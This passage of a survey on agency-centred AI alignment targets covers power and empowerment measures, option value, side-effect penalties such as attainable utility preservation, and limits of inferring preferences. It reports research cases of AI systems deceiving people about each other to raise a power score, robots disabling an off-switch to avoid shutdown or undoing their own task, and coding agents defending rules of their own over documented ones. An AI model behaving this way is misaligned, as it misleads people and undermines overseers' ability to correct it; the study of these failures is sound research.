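Other predictions are less welcome. An assistant that takes no view on what people should want can still withhold options from them. Suppose it could give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. With the 2025 settings, for a person with about 100 attainable goals, the assistant would hand over the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at each step was below about one in a million. Heitzig and Potham also find that the assistant would usually let people pause it but not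 destroy it, which a later section examines.

It might also deceive people about each other. In another example from 2025, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the first person's chance of attaining their goal, then the second person's.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | ¾, ¾ | ⅓, 1 |
| First defects | 1, ⅓ | ⅙, ⅙ |

Each player can cooperate or defect, and does better by choosing the opposite of what they expect the other to choose. If both have correct beliefs, one defects and the other cooperates. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the sum in *P* is 1 + 9 = 10. If the assistant convinces each player that the other will defect, both cooperate and the sum falls to about 3.6, which is a large improvement by this measure.

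Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power. London and Heidari would classify this effect as deception. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between people's beliefs about each other and the assistant's predictions. That would discourage this kind of lie, but designers would be adding honesty as a separate goal, because increasing people's power does not guarantee it.

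### The simulation

The 2025 experiment used a small grid with one robot and one simulated person. A locked door that only the robot could open separated the person from a green square they wanted to reach. The robot did not know about the green square and treated every open cell as a possible goal. It first learned how the person would move towards each cell and then learned its own behaviour from the resulting power scores, with temporary bonuses for exploring. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

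This shows that the measure can produce a useful sequence of actions without inferring the person's goals. It does not show an advantage over empowerment, because opening the door also increases the number of places the person can reach, and the experiment did not compare the measure with any other method. The experiment involved only one person, so it could not test fairness. It also did not test menus, confirmation, commitments or deception. Heitzig and Potham described a version with neural networks but reported no results from it, and they were unsure whether the second stage of learning would always converge.

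The 2026 paper contains proofs and small worked examples but no new experiment with a learning assistant. Heitzig and Potham leave large environments, methods for estimating power at scale, and trials with real people to later work. They also ask independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

### Dependence on the model of people and the list of goals

The assistant calculates people's power from its model of how they act rather than observing it, so an error in the model can look like a gain in power. If the model overestimates how well people follow instructions, handing someone a 200-page manual may seem to put dozens of new goals within their reach. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and warn that training could produce models that are convenient but wrong. Underestimating people would make the assistant withhold options they could use well.

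In the 2025 version of the model, people assume that the assistant will do the worst thing it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage the assistant to make commitments, not for its realism. The model can also let people's reliability vary with the situation. This would give the assistant a reason to put people in situations where they choose well, perhaps by giving them more time to think or keeping them away from difficult decisions.

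The list of goals matters just as much. Every goal counts equally, so the result depends on how finely the list divides them. A list might contain ten goals for the room behind door B, one for each chair, but only one for the room behind door C. An assistant that could open only one door would then choose B, even if people hardly ever wanted to go there. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion. One remedy is to give more weight to goals that people are more likely to have. This would move the assistant towards goal inference, which a later section discusses.

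Another remedy they consider is to take the list directly from the world model, by counting every possible continuation of events as a goal. This removes the designers' discretion but brings back the problem of the switches. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, if the list contains only the person's four possible goals, the interface that can reach them gives 2 bits, while the switches don't help to reach any of them. If every continuation counts, and we ignore discounting, the switches give 9.2 bits and the useful interface gives 4.8. Goal-attainment power therefore avoids the failure of empowerment only if somebody first decides which differences in the world could matter to people. Sen wanted to leave that decision to public reasoning, and Heitzig and Potham's axioms do not settle it.

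## Preserving options and attainable utility

All the targets so far give an assistant something to bring about or increase. A more modest aim is for the assistant to leave options intact while it does some other job. In the 1970s, economists worked out when it is worth giving something up to keep an option open.

### When waiting beats building

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied irreversible decisions. Suppose a town owns a forest and can clear it for farmland this year or next, but can never restore it. The farmland would bring in $30 million this year and $100 million after that, so clearing now is worth $130 million. The standing forest is worth $10 million this year. After that, it is worth $200 million if a plant there contains a useful drug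 and $20 million if not. These outcomes are equally likely, so the average is $110 million. The town will learn by next year whether the plant contains the drug.

If the town has to decide for good today, it should clear the forest, because preserving it is worth only 10 + 110 = $120 million. But it can also wait, then keep the forest if the drug exists and clear it if not:

10 + ½ × 200 + ½ × 100 = 160.

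Waiting is therefore worth $30 million more than clearing now. The town is comparing only averages, so the difference doesn't come from a dislike of risk.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, stresses that the argument holds only when uncertainty, irreversibility and learning are all present. If the town would learn nothing by next year, waiting would be worth only $120 million. If it could restore the forest for free, it should clear the forest now and restore it if the drug turned up, a plan worth 30 + 150 = $180 million.

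Arrow and Fisher called the value of learning **quasi-option value**. With *V* and *D* as the later values of the forest and the farmland, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it in a form equivalent to

E[max(*V*, *D*)] − max(E[*V*], E[*D*]).

Here it is 150 − 110 = $40 million. It is never negative, because choosing after learning is at least as good on average as choosing before. The same formula gives 0.2 for the value of opening door B in the hall with four doors, where the assistant was 80% sure of C. The theory of business investment uses a slightly different quantity, the investor's gain from being able to postpone. Fisher argued that the two are equivalent, but in this example the second is only $30 million, because clearing at once would have been the better choice without the chance to learn.

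Waiting is not always right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone built. If the town could find the drug only by starting to cut down trees, it would learn nothing by waiting. Delay can also have irreversible effects. Postponing limits on carbon emissions avoids costs that may prove unnecessary, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime. Quasi-option value can also be small in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

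### From forests to robots

Designers who give a robot a task are in a similar position to the town. They will probably leave something out of the reward, and correcting the reward later won't help if the robot has already destroyed what they left out. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turned this into an assistance game in which the robot has a probability *p* of learning the true reward *R* at each step. Until it does, its best policy is to maximise

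(1 − *p*) E[*R*(*s*)] + *p* E[*V*(*s*; *R*)],

with future steps discounted by (1 − *p*)γ. The first term is the average reward over everything the designers might have meant. In the second, *V*(*s*; *R*) is the most the robot could achieve from state *s* once it knew the true reward. This term is an average of maximums, like E[max(*V*, *D*)] in the forest example. The proof also relies on Arrow and Fisher's assumption about learning, since nothing the robot does can make the true reward arrive sooner.

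Researchers had already been using penalties of roughly this form. The simplest penalises a robot for making its starting state unreachable, but this treats breaking one vase and breaking a hundred as equally bad. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead measured how many states the robot had put out of reach:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) Σ max(ρ(*s*′; *x*) − ρ(*s*; *x*), 0).

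Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is a baseline state, and the sum covers all *N* possible states *x*. The reachability ρ(*s*; *x*) is the expected value of γⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps the robot needs to get from *s* to *x*. If γ = 1 and the environment is deterministic, ρ is 1 when the robot can reach *x* from *s* and 0 when it can't.

In a simple example, a robot starts in the top left square of a room with two rows of three squares. Its destination is the top right square, and it will break a vase if it enters the square between them. There are 11 possible states: five with the vase intact and the robot in one of the other squares, and six with the vase broken and the robot in any square. Going straight through makes the first five states unreachable, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 5/11 ≈ 0.45. Going around by the bottom row incurs no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues note that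 a penalty for reducing empowerment could miss such damage, because a robot can destroy one option and create another without changing the total.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

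*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

*Q*ᵢ is the Q-value for auxiliary goal *i*, assuming the best possible actions afterwards, and ∅ means doing nothing. The division stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the robot in the room with the vase has two auxiliary goals, reaching the bottom middle square and reaching it with the vase intact. Each goal gives a reward of 1 on arrival, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9.

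| First move | Q-value for reaching the square | Q-value for reaching it with the vase intact | Total change from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Down | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Right, breaking the vase | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |

The Q-values for waiting sum to 1.62. With λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' usual setting, the penalty is 0.67 × 0.90/1.62 ≈ 0.37 for breaking the vase and 0.07 for moving down.

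Moving down does no harm, but it brings the robot closer to both auxiliary goals, and AUP penalises gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalise gains to discourage the robot from resisting shutdown. If the designers are about to switch the robot off and it does nothing, it will soon be unable to pursue any goal. Disabling the switch would raise all its Q-values, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter the robot from doing so.

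### The choice of baseline

Both penalties compare the robot's situation with a **baseline**, and a poor choice of baseline gives the robot a reason to behave badly.

One option is to use the starting state as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, states that contain the sushi become unreachable, so the robot took the sushi off the belt to avoid the penalty. Preventing changes that the robot did not cause is called **interference**.

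Another possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had never acted. The customer then gets the sushi in the baseline too, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But suppose the robot's task is to rescue a vase that will otherwise fall off a conveyor belt and break. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. In the experiments, many versions of the robot collected the reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called **offsetting**.

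AUP uses a third baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The robot is then penalized for the rescue only once and gains nothing by undoing it. But comparing only the next moment misses delayed effects. If the robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and after that it will break even if the robot does nothing, so the breakage is never penalized. Some versions of AUP address this by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice.

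Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a case that even this does not fix. A robot has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the robot has no reason to close the door.

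Their own method treats the current task as the first of two, with the second still unknown. The robot earns a bonus for being able to do the second task, but only as well as an imaginary robot that had done nothing since the start. In a world without chance, its credit for each possible future task *i* is proportional to

min(*V*ᵢ(*s*), *V*ᵢ(*s*′)),

where *s*′ is the imaginary robot's state. Saving the sushi earns nothing, because by default the customer would have eaten it. Closing the door does earn something, because in the baseline the vase is safe. Krakovna and colleagues proved that the method gives no reason to interfere when nothing is left to chance. An exact version avoided both interference and side effects in the small worlds where they could compute it. A neural-network version still caused about one side effect per run in a puzzle with three boxes.

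Comparing from the beginning also restores the agent's incentive to offset its effects. In a deterministic environment, this method gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the second baseline, and in 2018 an agent with the discounted form of that penalty put the rescued vase back on the belt. Closing the door is considerate and returning the vase defeats the purpose of the task, but both move the world back towards the baseline, so the baseline alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

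Defining "doing nothing" is also hard. If a robot driving along a winding road does nothing, it crashes, so spilling coffee in the car would not count as a side effect when compared with that outcome.

### The experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 in five tiny gridworlds:

- **Options:** reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner.
- **Damage:** reach a goal without bumping into a person who is walking up and down.
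- **Correction:** leave an off-switch alone, even though being switched off means not reaching the goal.
- **Offset:** rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and don't put it back.
- **Interference:** don't stop a pallet that is on its way to a person.

They also tested relative reachability and versions of AUP with one feature changed.

| Version | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Full AUP | None |
| AUP learned by trial and error, looking one step ahead | Correction |
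| AUP compared with the starting state | Correction, Interference |
| AUP compared with never having acted | Offset |
| AUP penalising losses only | Correction |
| Relative reachability | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

The auxiliary goals were random and did not refer to crates or people. The experiments usually used thirty, but five were enough in the Options test. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that different goals tend to depend on the same things. Broken factory equipment, for example, makes almost any product harder to make.

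The Correction result is less impressive than it looks. Full AUP had a perfect model of the world and planned nine steps ahead, while the version that had to learn from experience disabled the switch. AUP's lead over relative reachability also came mostly from the baseline and from penalising gains, rather than from using goals instead of states. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same design choices. When the penalty strength, λ, was above 1, the robot never finished its task, because reaching the goal ends the run and with it every auxiliary goal.

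Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. The agent earned rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and the experimenters counted damage to fragile green ones as side effects. With an AUP penalty based on a single auxiliary goal, the agent caused 28% to 75% as many side effects as it did without the penalty, depending on the task. It earned at least as much reward with the penalty in three of the four tasks and less in the other.

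In the game SafeLife, Turner and colleagues found that one auxiliary goal was enough to reduce side effects, but the choice of goal mattered. Their goal had some structure, although they called it randomly generated. They trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into one number, and used that number as the reward. A plainer random goal, made without this network, clearly reduced side effects in only one task. Using more than two goals made the results worse, and they could not explain why.

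### The robot's options and other people's

All the Q-values in AUP are the robot's own. Preserving them protects people only if people can also bring about whatever the robot still can. This often holds for physical damage, since once a vase is broken, neither the robot nor anyone else can put flowers in it.

AUP fails when the robot can undo something that a person can't. Suppose a robot locks door B and keeps the key. The robot then needs one extra step to reach the room. With γ = 0.996, as in the 2019 experiments, this lowers the Q-value of reaching the room by only 0.4%, but a person without a key can no longer get in. Conversely, if the robot gives the person its only key, AUP penalises the robot for losing access, even though the person has gained access. A robot that values its own options for their own sake may also resist correction, a problem that a later section covers.

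Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replaced the robot's own future abilities with those of others. When the robot finishes its task in state *s*, it receives an extra reward of

α Σ P(*V*) *V*(*s*),

discounted by one step. Each *V* measures how well some other agent could do from there, P(*V*) is the probability that this measure is the right one, and α sets how much the robot cares. If the next person in the hall wants room C with a probability of 0.8 and room B otherwise, locking B lowers the sum from 1 to 0.8. Another version counts only the worst case, which falls from 1 to 0 however unlikely it is that anyone wants B. A third gives no credit for making others better off than they were at the start, which brings it closer to merely preserving options.

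These variants fix the problem with the key, but the robot then needs some idea of what other people might want and what they can do. AUP's random goals were appealing because they did not require this.

By 2026, researchers were adapting AUP more often than applying it unchanged. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use a penalty modelled on AUP's to let weaker systems restrain a stronger one. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes, as Heitzig and Potham do, that AUP and the future-tasks method protect the agent's own options, and adds that they do so only through an extra term in the reward. Its own method instead uses a constraint that first rules out actions that would harm the recipient unacceptably, then uses other objectives to choose among the rest.

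### Keeping humanity's options open

Some philosophers apply the same reasoning to humanity as a whole. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, and then take time to work out what kind of future would be best. Ord calls this period the long reflection. People should be confident of the general direction before taking steps they can't reverse, such as redesigning human biology, but they would not have to settle every moral question first.

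William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), worries about "lock-in", in which one set of values becomes permanent, for example because the people who control advanced AI use it to entrench their own. He would prefer a world in which different societies try out different ideas and people can move towards the better ones. He accepts the paradox that preventing lock-in may require making some institutions permanent, such as protections for free debate.

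In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson objected to the long reflection, arguing that irreversible change is normal. Millions of small choices add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take global control far more intrusive than what is needed to avoid a nuclear war. If so, the attempt to keep options open could itself do lasting harm.

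The argument also depends on who will make the choice later. The calculation for the forest assumed that next year's council would pick whichever use had turned out to be worth more. If that council will clear the forest regardless of what it learns, waiting is worth only 10 + 100 = $110 million, and this year's council would do better to clear it now. Likewise, postponing irreversible choices is worth much less if the people who eventually make them will ignore what humanity has learned through reflection.

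## Does the AI need to know what people want?

Agency-centred targets are attractive partly because they seem to spare an assistant the job of finding out what people want. The argument for them has three premises:

1. An assistant cannot reliably infer people's wants from their behaviour.
2. Acting on a wrong guess is costly.
3. Widening people's options helps them whatever they want.

If all three premises are true, an assistant should focus on what people can do and let them choose their own goals. Heitzig and Potham rely on a version of the first premise. They argue that people's goals change, that behaviour is not enough to determine what those goals are, and that predictions about them will always be uncertain.

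### Behaviour fits many explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of estimating a reward function from behaviour. It is difficult even when people make no systematic mistakes. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, an assistant can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This fits the behaviour perfectly, but it confuses the reward of an action with the value of where the action leads. If someone in a hall usually walks through a particular door, the assistant will conclude that they enjoy going through that door. It will predict their choices correctly in that hall but wrongly in a building where the same door leads to a cellar. Watching people in several environments can reduce this ambiguity, and some predictions about new situations are the same for every reward function that fits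 the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a worse problem with people who do make systematic mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a **planner** *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The assistant can observe only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. Suppose someone always goes through door C. At least four explanations fit:

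| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| The room behind C | Well |
| To avoid the room behind C | So badly that they always get what they least want |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed habit that ignores rewards |
| To perform each action they in fact perform | By taking whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

The second explanation reverses both the planner and the reward in the first. If −*p* is the planner that does with any reward what *p* would do with its opposite, then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), because the two minus signs cancel. Under this explanation, the person has the reward −*R* and minimises it, which produces exactly the same behaviour as maximising *R*.

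More observation does not help, because the explanations fit equally well even if the assistant already knows what the person would do in every state, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Adding only a few symbols to a program for the first explanation produces the second. The programs for the third and fourth are among the shortest, since they contain little beyond the policy itself.

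Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that any sensible account of a real person is longer than these. It would have to record the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results are limited to "reasonable" programming languages, because someone could always invent a language in which the right answer is short.

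### What assumptions and language add

People judge each other's goals every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they do not learn from observation alone. One such assumption is that people seldom work against their own interests. This rules out the second explanation, and a designer can build the assumption into an AI. Assistance games do this by assuming that people choose roughly well.

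How much an assistant can learn depends on how much its designer assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning how to get what they want. If we assume only that their average performance approaches the best possible, the assistant can in general learn only which action they prefer in each state. It would know that someone prefers door C, but not by how much, or which door they would rank second. If we assume that they follow the Boltzmann model, the assistant can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often they visit each state. But following that model exactly requires perfect knowledge of what every action is worth, which nobody has.

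*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the estimated reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that adding a list of known biases to the model will be enough, since psychologists may have missed some. They would start by assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, which rules out many strange models of how people plan without treating people as perfect.

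An assistant can also ask people what they want. It must then assume that people usually mean what they say, because an answer is also behaviour, and someone who always worked against their own interests might say "B" when they wanted C. This assumption is no bolder than the others. A bigger difficulty is that people leave things out. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 100 conversations between users and coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have used the project itself to infer about half of the useful requirements that users added later.

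Their main example is a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to make the software retry the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice.

Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements. The user's first instruction covered at most two of them, and the agent could discover the rest by examining the project. When given all five in writing, the eight strongest models they tested completed between 61% and 83% of the tasks. When the models got only the first instruction, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, fell from 64% to 11%. Up to three rounds of feedback from a simulated user raised success rates, but not to the level the models reached with all five requirements in writing.

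These results give the first premise limited support. The agents could have found the missing information, and in 72 of 100 failures that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent had mishandled the evidence. In a quarter of the failures, it had replaced a documented rule with one of its own and kept defending it. These failures show a lack of skill, and newer models may be more skilled, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies however skilled the observer is. Agents told to treat the instruction as evidence of what was needed also met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first attempt than agents told to follow it literally. Finally, the tests concern what a project requires, which is easier to check than what a person wants from a career or a friendship.

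### Empowerment against goal inference

Du and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in 2020. In a small simulated grid, heavy blocks trap a person who is trying to reach a particular square. An AI assistant can move the blocks but does not know which square the person wants. One version of the assistant infers the goal from the person's movements, and another maximises the person's empowerment. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

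| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal, any square possible | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Infers the goal, two candidates including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal, two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

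Empowerment never failed, but in the centre it took nearly twice as long as goal inference with a short, correct list. When goal inference failed, the assistant had guessed wrong and moved a block onto the square the person wanted. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither did anything useful until time ran out.

A better inference method might have avoided this. Someone who stands next to a block and waits is giving a fairly strong hint, but this assistant could not use that hint or ask a question. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant also showed in 2025 that a long list of possible goals is less of an obstacle than it was in 2020. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by switching to empowerment when the person is stuck.

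They also tested a simplified measure of empowerment on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls. It could not see the flags, but it had a record of the player's last 20 inputs. Each participant played 50 rounds with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one that earned a bonus for keeping the craft controllable. The bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. Players also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. They reported more control over the craft, but this difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions.

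The improvement is large, but the study did not compare empowerment with goal inference. Both copilots were rewarded in training for landing between the flags, which encouraged both to infer the flags' location from the player's inputs. Controllability was a small addition to that reward. When Du and colleagues gave it too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* extended the approach to larger problems in 2024. Its method, called empowerment via successor representations, trains one model to predict future states from the current state and the person's action, and another to predict them without the action. The assistant earns a reward when the first model predicts better, because the person's action is then affecting what happens. The method estimates effective empowerment, which measures people's influence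 given how they actually behave.

The main test was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The assistant's partner was a program trained to imitate human players. Higher scores are better:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' measure | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
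| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in all three kitchens. In one of them, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, though a different pot was nearly full. But reward inference did about as well as random actions in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so it is a poor representative of goal inference. The experiment shows that effective empowerment works with a simulated partner, but not how it compares with a good inference method or how it works with people.

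### The theorem and its assumptions

The same paper's theorem linking empowerment to reward offers a mathematical reason to expect empowerment to help. Let ℰ be a person's effective empowerment and *J* the reward they obtain on average over all the goals they might have, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the person follows the Boltzmann model with parameter β, then over a long enough horizon

√ℰ ≤ (β/*e*) *J*,

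where *e* ≈ 2.72. The proof has three steps:

1. In the distant future, where people end up depends on their goals and no longer directly on what they do now. Their present actions therefore carry no more information about distant states than about their goals.
2. People with little to gain choose almost at random under the Boltzmann model, so their actions reveal little about their goals. This information is at most (β*J*/*e*)².
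3. Effective empowerment is therefore at most (β*J*/*e*)², and taking square roots gives the theorem.

In the first step, a person's actions give information about the distant future only because they reveal the person's goal. The assistant never estimates that goal, but over a long horizon it favours situations in which people's behaviour would reveal their goals.

The theorem guarantees a minimum reward, which is weaker than guaranteeing an improvement. With β = 4, raising ℰ from 0.25 to 0.36 raises the guaranteed minimum of *J* from 0.34 to 0.41, but the actual value could still fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

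Two further assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real people. One, already mentioned, is the strong assumption that people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. According to the paper, other distributions require a correction that favours the states people are more likely to value. Designers need to know something about what people want to make that correction.

The other assumption is that the person can reach every state given unlimited time. The proof uses this to ensure that the distant future does not depend on the present state. The assumption excludes irreversible changes, such as a broken vase or a sealed door, though irreversible losses are a main reason for wanting an assistant to protect options. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts the theorem to language models acting alone and keeps the assumptions about evenly spread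 rewards and Boltzmann choice.

The proof that empowerment serves people's goals depends on the Boltzmann model. This is awkward for the original argument, whose first premise is that we cannot trust such models enough to infer those goals from what people do.

### Keeping options open without valuing them

Even if all three premises are true, they may not favour an agency-centred target, because an assistant that cares only about preferences also keeps options open when it is unsure what the person wants. Suppose the person wants one of two doors opened. The assistant can open one door, which is worth 1 if it is the right one and 0 otherwise, or keep both available, which takes longer and is worth 0.9 in either case. Opening only the likelier door is worth *p* on average, where *p* is the probability that the person wants that door. The assistant should therefore keep both available unless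 it is more than 90% sure which door the person wants.

The same calculation can include the harm from a wrong guess. If opening the wrong door is worth −5, opening one door is worth *p* − 5(1 − *p*), and the assistant should keep both doors available unless it is more than 98.3% sure of its guess. The assistant may also be able to ask. If asking reduces the value of the outcome by 0.05 and always gets a correct answer, it is worth 0.95, which is better than keeping both doors available. In the original example, the assistant should then ask unless it is more than 95% sure.

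*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes its coding assistant as not trying to infer the programmer's goal. But the assistant follows a rule of writing only code to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, and this rule has the same form as inferring a goal.

The two targets lead to different actions when the assistant is confident. If it is 96% sure that the person wants door C, and nobody is there to ask, an assistant that aims to satisfy preferences opens only C. An assistant that values the person's options keeps both doors available, at an average loss of 0.06. Whether that loss is justified depends partly on whether having a choice is good in itself, which evidence about the person's goals cannot settle.

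The better choice also depends on whether the assistant's confidence is justified. If the assistant is right only 80% of the time when it claims to be 96% sure, opening one door is worth 0.8, and keeping both available would have been better. The first premise is most useful here, because people who distrust an assistant's estimates have a reason to give it a rule that does not depend on those estimates, even if they think only preference satisfaction matters in the end. This reason weakens as the estimates become more reliable.

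### What goal-neutral measures assume

The third premise, that wider options help people whatever they want, also depends on assumptions about people. Someone who wants the room behind C but chooses against their own interests will still reach it if only C is open. If the assistant opens B as well, they will go through B instead. Wider options help people only if they choose reasonably well, so anyone who defends this premise has to accept the same normative assumption that makes goal inference possible.

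Widening people's options also cannot help with every conceivable goal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that applies when an agent knows nothing about which reward function is right. Whatever the agent does, it will fall short of the best possible result for some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. This applies both to an assistant that widens people's options and to one that guesses their goals. To do better, an assistant has to treat some goals as more likely or more important than others.

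Goal-neutral measures do this implicitly. Heitzig and Potham's measure adds up *C*^ζ over a list of possible goals, where *C* is the attainability of each goal and ζ is the preference for reliability. If ζ were 1, the sum would be the number of goals multiplied by their average attainability. Maximising it would be the same as satisfying the preferences of someone equally likely to have any goal on the list. So the number of entries a room has on the list can matter more than how often people want to go there.

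Empowerment relies on a similar assumption, because someone has to decide which states count as different. Effective empowerment can give little weight to states people never visit, but only because people's behaviour is evidence of what they want. An assistant therefore doesn't need to know a person's current goal, but its designers still need a view of which goals people might have and how they pursue them.

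### Between the two targets

Heitzig and Potham want to find out whether a completely goal-neutral assistant can be both safe and useful, but they also suggest a compromise. The assistant would start out ignorant of people's goals, learn about them from evidence, and weight each goal by its current probability:

*I* = log₂ Σ *p*(*g*) *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ.

If every goal is equally likely, this measure differs from the original only by a constant, so the assistant behaves as before. If one goal is certain, only that goal's attainability matters, so the assistant helps the person attain it. Designers could choose a point between these extremes by adjusting how quickly the assistant learns about goals and how quickly it forgets.

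If the payoffs in the two-door example are treated as attainabilities, opening only the likelier door gives a sum of *p*, and keeping both available gives 0.9^ζ. With ζ = 1, the assistant stops keeping both available at 90% certainty, as the preference-satisfier does. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham favour, it stops at 81%, since 0.9² = 0.81. The preference for reliability, combined with beliefs about goals, unexpectedly makes this assistant give up an option sooner than one that cares only about preferences.

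Limiting what the assistant learns can counteract this. Suppose it always averages its estimate with an even split between the two doors. Even when the evidence makes it certain of C, it will act on a probability of 75%. That is below 81%, so it will keep both doors available. In effect, its designers have decided in advance that no evidence about what the person wants will justify giving up the other door.

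## Wants shaped by hardship or by the AI

Knowing exactly what someone wants does not settle whether an assistant should act on it. People with few options sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have, and an assistant may change the wants of someone who talks to it every day. In either case, it is unclear whether satisfying the resulting preference helps the person.

### Learning not to want

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to illustrate **adaptive preferences**, which have adjusted to a restricted set of options. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping it away from them does not make it worse off by its own ranking. Elster objected that the fox's preference cannot justify keeping the grapes out of reach, because their being out of reach is what caused it.

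He distinguished learning from this kind of adaptation, which happens without the person noticing. Someone who settles on a town or a village after living in both has learned something, but if they would come to prefer whichever place they moved to, they have only got used to living there.

Sen applied the argument to poverty. One of his examples is a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned to expect less, not because they were healthier.

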